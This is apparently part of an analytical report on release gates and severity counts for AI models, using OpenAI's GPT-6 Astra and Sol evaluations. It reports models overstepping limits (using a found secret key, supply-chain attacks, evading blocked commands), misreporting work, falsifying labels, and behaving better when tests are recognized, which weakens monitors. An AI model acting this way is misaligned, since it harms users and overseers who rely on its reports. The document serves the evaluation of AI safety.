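These results come from the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's set of hard cases, so OpenAI also measured undesired responses among real users during A/B tests. The two sets of results sometimes differed. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on the hard cases but better in real use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the real-use result. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on both, though OpenAI had low confidence in the real-use result.

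OpenAI warns that the measurements from real use have wide error bars, because undesired responses are very rare and the A/B tests are small. If the rate of bad conversations doubled from one in 10,000 with the old version to two in 10,000 with the new one, a small A/B test would usually miss the increase. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 235,000 conversations per version, according to Miller's formula adapted to two separate groups of users.

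OpenAI doesn't state how large a regression would have stopped the release. A gate that blocked any regression from the predecessor, in any category, would have stopped both models. That isn't obviously the better decision, because it would have left users of the Thinking model with a predecessor that apparently did worse on emotional reliance in real conversations.

### Severity counts for GPT-6 Astra

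OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the number of severe cases for two successive models on the same tasks. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than two months after agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

After that incident, OpenAI introduced what it calls blocking alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what its users and developers intend. Staff can't use an Astra model widely as a coding agent until it has been through these tests and a period of restricted use. The card's sections on internal use and alignment don't give a pass mark, so readers can't tell from them what would make a model fail.

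The count comes from a simulated release. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had both GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and GPT-6 Astra write a new final turn. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor model then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, judging mainly by each model's written reasoning. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan.

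GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither received a level 4 flag. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read messages on the company's chat system.

If the flags are independent and the two models have equal rates, each of the 107 flags is equally likely to belong to either model, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 73 to 34 is about 0.0002. The reduction is 53%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 69%. OpenAI's launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), gives only "roughly half as many flags" from more than 54,000 tasks. Readers can't calculate the interval from that, and might reasonably assume that so many tasks had produced a more precise result.

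Both models were given the same tasks, so a McNemar test would be more suitable, but it needs the number of tasks on which both were flagged. Any overlap would make the evidence stronger. If both were flagged on 20 tasks, for example, the tasks on which only one was flagged would split 53 to 14. The evidence would be weaker if tasks were related, and employees probably gave Codex many tasks about the same projects. If those relationships nearly doubled the standard error, the difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

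OpenAI doesn't report whether people confirmed the 107 flags. If the monitor wrongly flagged one task in 2,000, about 27 of each model's flags would be false, leaving 7 real ones for Astra and 46 for Sol. The relative improvement would then be larger than the one calculated from all the flags.

A more serious doubt is that the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehavior than Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra tends to write shorter, less informative reasoning than Sol, and that monitors given only the reasoning detect less of what Astra does. For the two models to have misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to be less than half as likely to catch Astra as Sol. The card doesn't rule this out. In OpenAI's other tests, monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, so a recount based on actions alone would be a useful check.

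Minor misbehaviour, flagged at level 1 or 2, also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. A gate based on either total would therefore have released Astra. But flags for credential searches increased, so a developer worried about leaked passwords would need a separate limit on those flags.

Two outside organizations, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also tested Astra. Apollo had it label data in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models and counted how often it falsified the labels. AISI gave it difficult security challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed such attacks far more often than Sol,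 though only against simulated targets and without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

| What the test counted | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above in coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Harmful side effects in office tasks, with usual instructions | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attempts to get round a blocked command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round a warning | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
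| Attacks on a decoy planted outside the task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed supply-chain attacks | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

A relative count gate would have blocked Astra's release if it used AISI's test, but not if it used any other row. The supply-chain test covers a much narrower situation than the coding tasks, but an attack on public software could harm many more people than a careless change to one company's code. Adding the rows together would therefore be a poor way to resolve the conflicting results.

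AISI's count also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. According to OpenAI's summary in the card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The summary gives no figure for Astra's predecessor, Sol, so its readers couldn't see that Astra had done worse.

### When a model recognizes the test

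A count of severe failures is misleading if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a candidate fails severely on 2% of real tasks, but recognizes half of the test tasks and behaves perfectly on those. In a test of 1,000 cases, it averages 10 severe failures. A baseline that fails severely on 1.5% of tasks and never recognizes a test averages 15. A gate that compares the two counts will usually replace the baseline with a worse model.

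In the simulated Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original records, which several models produced. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement.

Unvoiced suspicion might explain why Astra was flagged less often than Sol. If Astra were as prone to severe misbehaviour as Sol but behaved well whenever it recognized a simulation, it would have had to recognize more than half of the tasks on which it would otherwise have been flagged, far above 9.6%. Still, a model may be most suspicious when a task offers an obvious temptation, and those are the tasks that produce flags.

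The simulation was fairly realistic, which counts against this explanation. OpenAI showed another model pairs of records, one real and one with Astra's simulated turn, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% if it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra may notice different clues than that model did.

Apollo Research found voiced awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an older model, had a rate of 27.7% at the first setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. The 0.17% in the table therefore deserves much less weight than 17 cases in 10,000 runs normally would.

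Recognizing a test can also raise a model's count of severe failures. Astra often considered whether AISI's challenges were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in them. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the 29.2% overstates the danger to real software. AISI doesn't think this fully excuses the attacks, since they still broke the rules of the exercise. It also notes that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before attacking them. AISI was running further experiments on the question when OpenAI published the card.

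OpenAI suggests that when a model reasons about how a test will be graded, developers should treat the test like one whose questions leaked into training. A developer could report counts with and without the runs containing such reasoning, as OpenAI did for Codex, but this excludes only the runs in which the model states its suspicion. Counting severe failures in real traffic after release is a better check, though it finds them only after users have encountered them. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external tool use for misbehaviour.

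### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision first, and other outlets repeated its main points. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what work it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

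Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original report didn't name. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain said the two results were in tension, because an agent that keeps going despite obstacles is also more likely to exceed what the user authorized.

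This resembles the conflict in the 200-case example, but these reports give no count, rate or threshold for GPT-6.1 Astra. The regression might have been a few severe deceptions or a slight decline in thousands of ordinary progress reports, which a count gate would treat very differently. AISI's 29.2% is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, though some readers may mistake it for the reason for the decision because Eastern Eye reports both in one article.

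OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its card, which reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognizing tests. After finding regressions in its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), OpenAI adjusted which requests the model refuses.

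OpenAI thus released GPT-6.2 with some form of one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it in exchange for other improvements. Outsiders could have told which if OpenAI had published a limit on misleading reports and both models' results.

### Why incidents can't measure a gate

Finding out whether a count gate would have stopped a harmful release requires applying it to the scores of both the old and new versions. Published averages and descriptions such as "light regressions" aren't enough for that. The Astra card gives counts for both models, but the gate would have approved the release based on those counts, and a count of flags doesn't measure how much harm anyone suffered later.

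Even full test scores for every public incident would give a biased estimate of how well a count gate works. Suppose a developer makes 100 updates, five of which would do serious harm if released, and a count gate would stop four of those five along with ten harmless updates. If the developer doesn't use the gate, the public learns of five incidents. Applying the gate to those incidents afterwards would show that it catches 80% of them, but would not reveal the ten false alarms. If the developer does use the gate, the public learns only of the one incident it let through, so the gate looks useless.

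Public records also omit harm that nobody traces to an update. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it appeared in so many conversations. Users began reporting the Anthropic faults in early August, but for weeks Anthropic couldn't distinguish those reports from the usual complaints. An update that caused one more wrong drug dose in every 100,000 answers might never produce a recognizable pattern.

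Holding back an update leaves users with the old version, which has failures of its own, so the harm prevented is the difference between the harm caused by each version. A gate on new models wouldn't have run when Anthropic changed how it spread traffic between its servers, because the model hadn't changed.

A developer could measure a gate's accuracy properly by running it on every update for a year without acting on the results, then comparing those results with the severe failures found in use. This would reveal false alarms and misses. However, the developer would knowingly release some candidates that the gate had rejected, which is tolerable only if the failures are mild.
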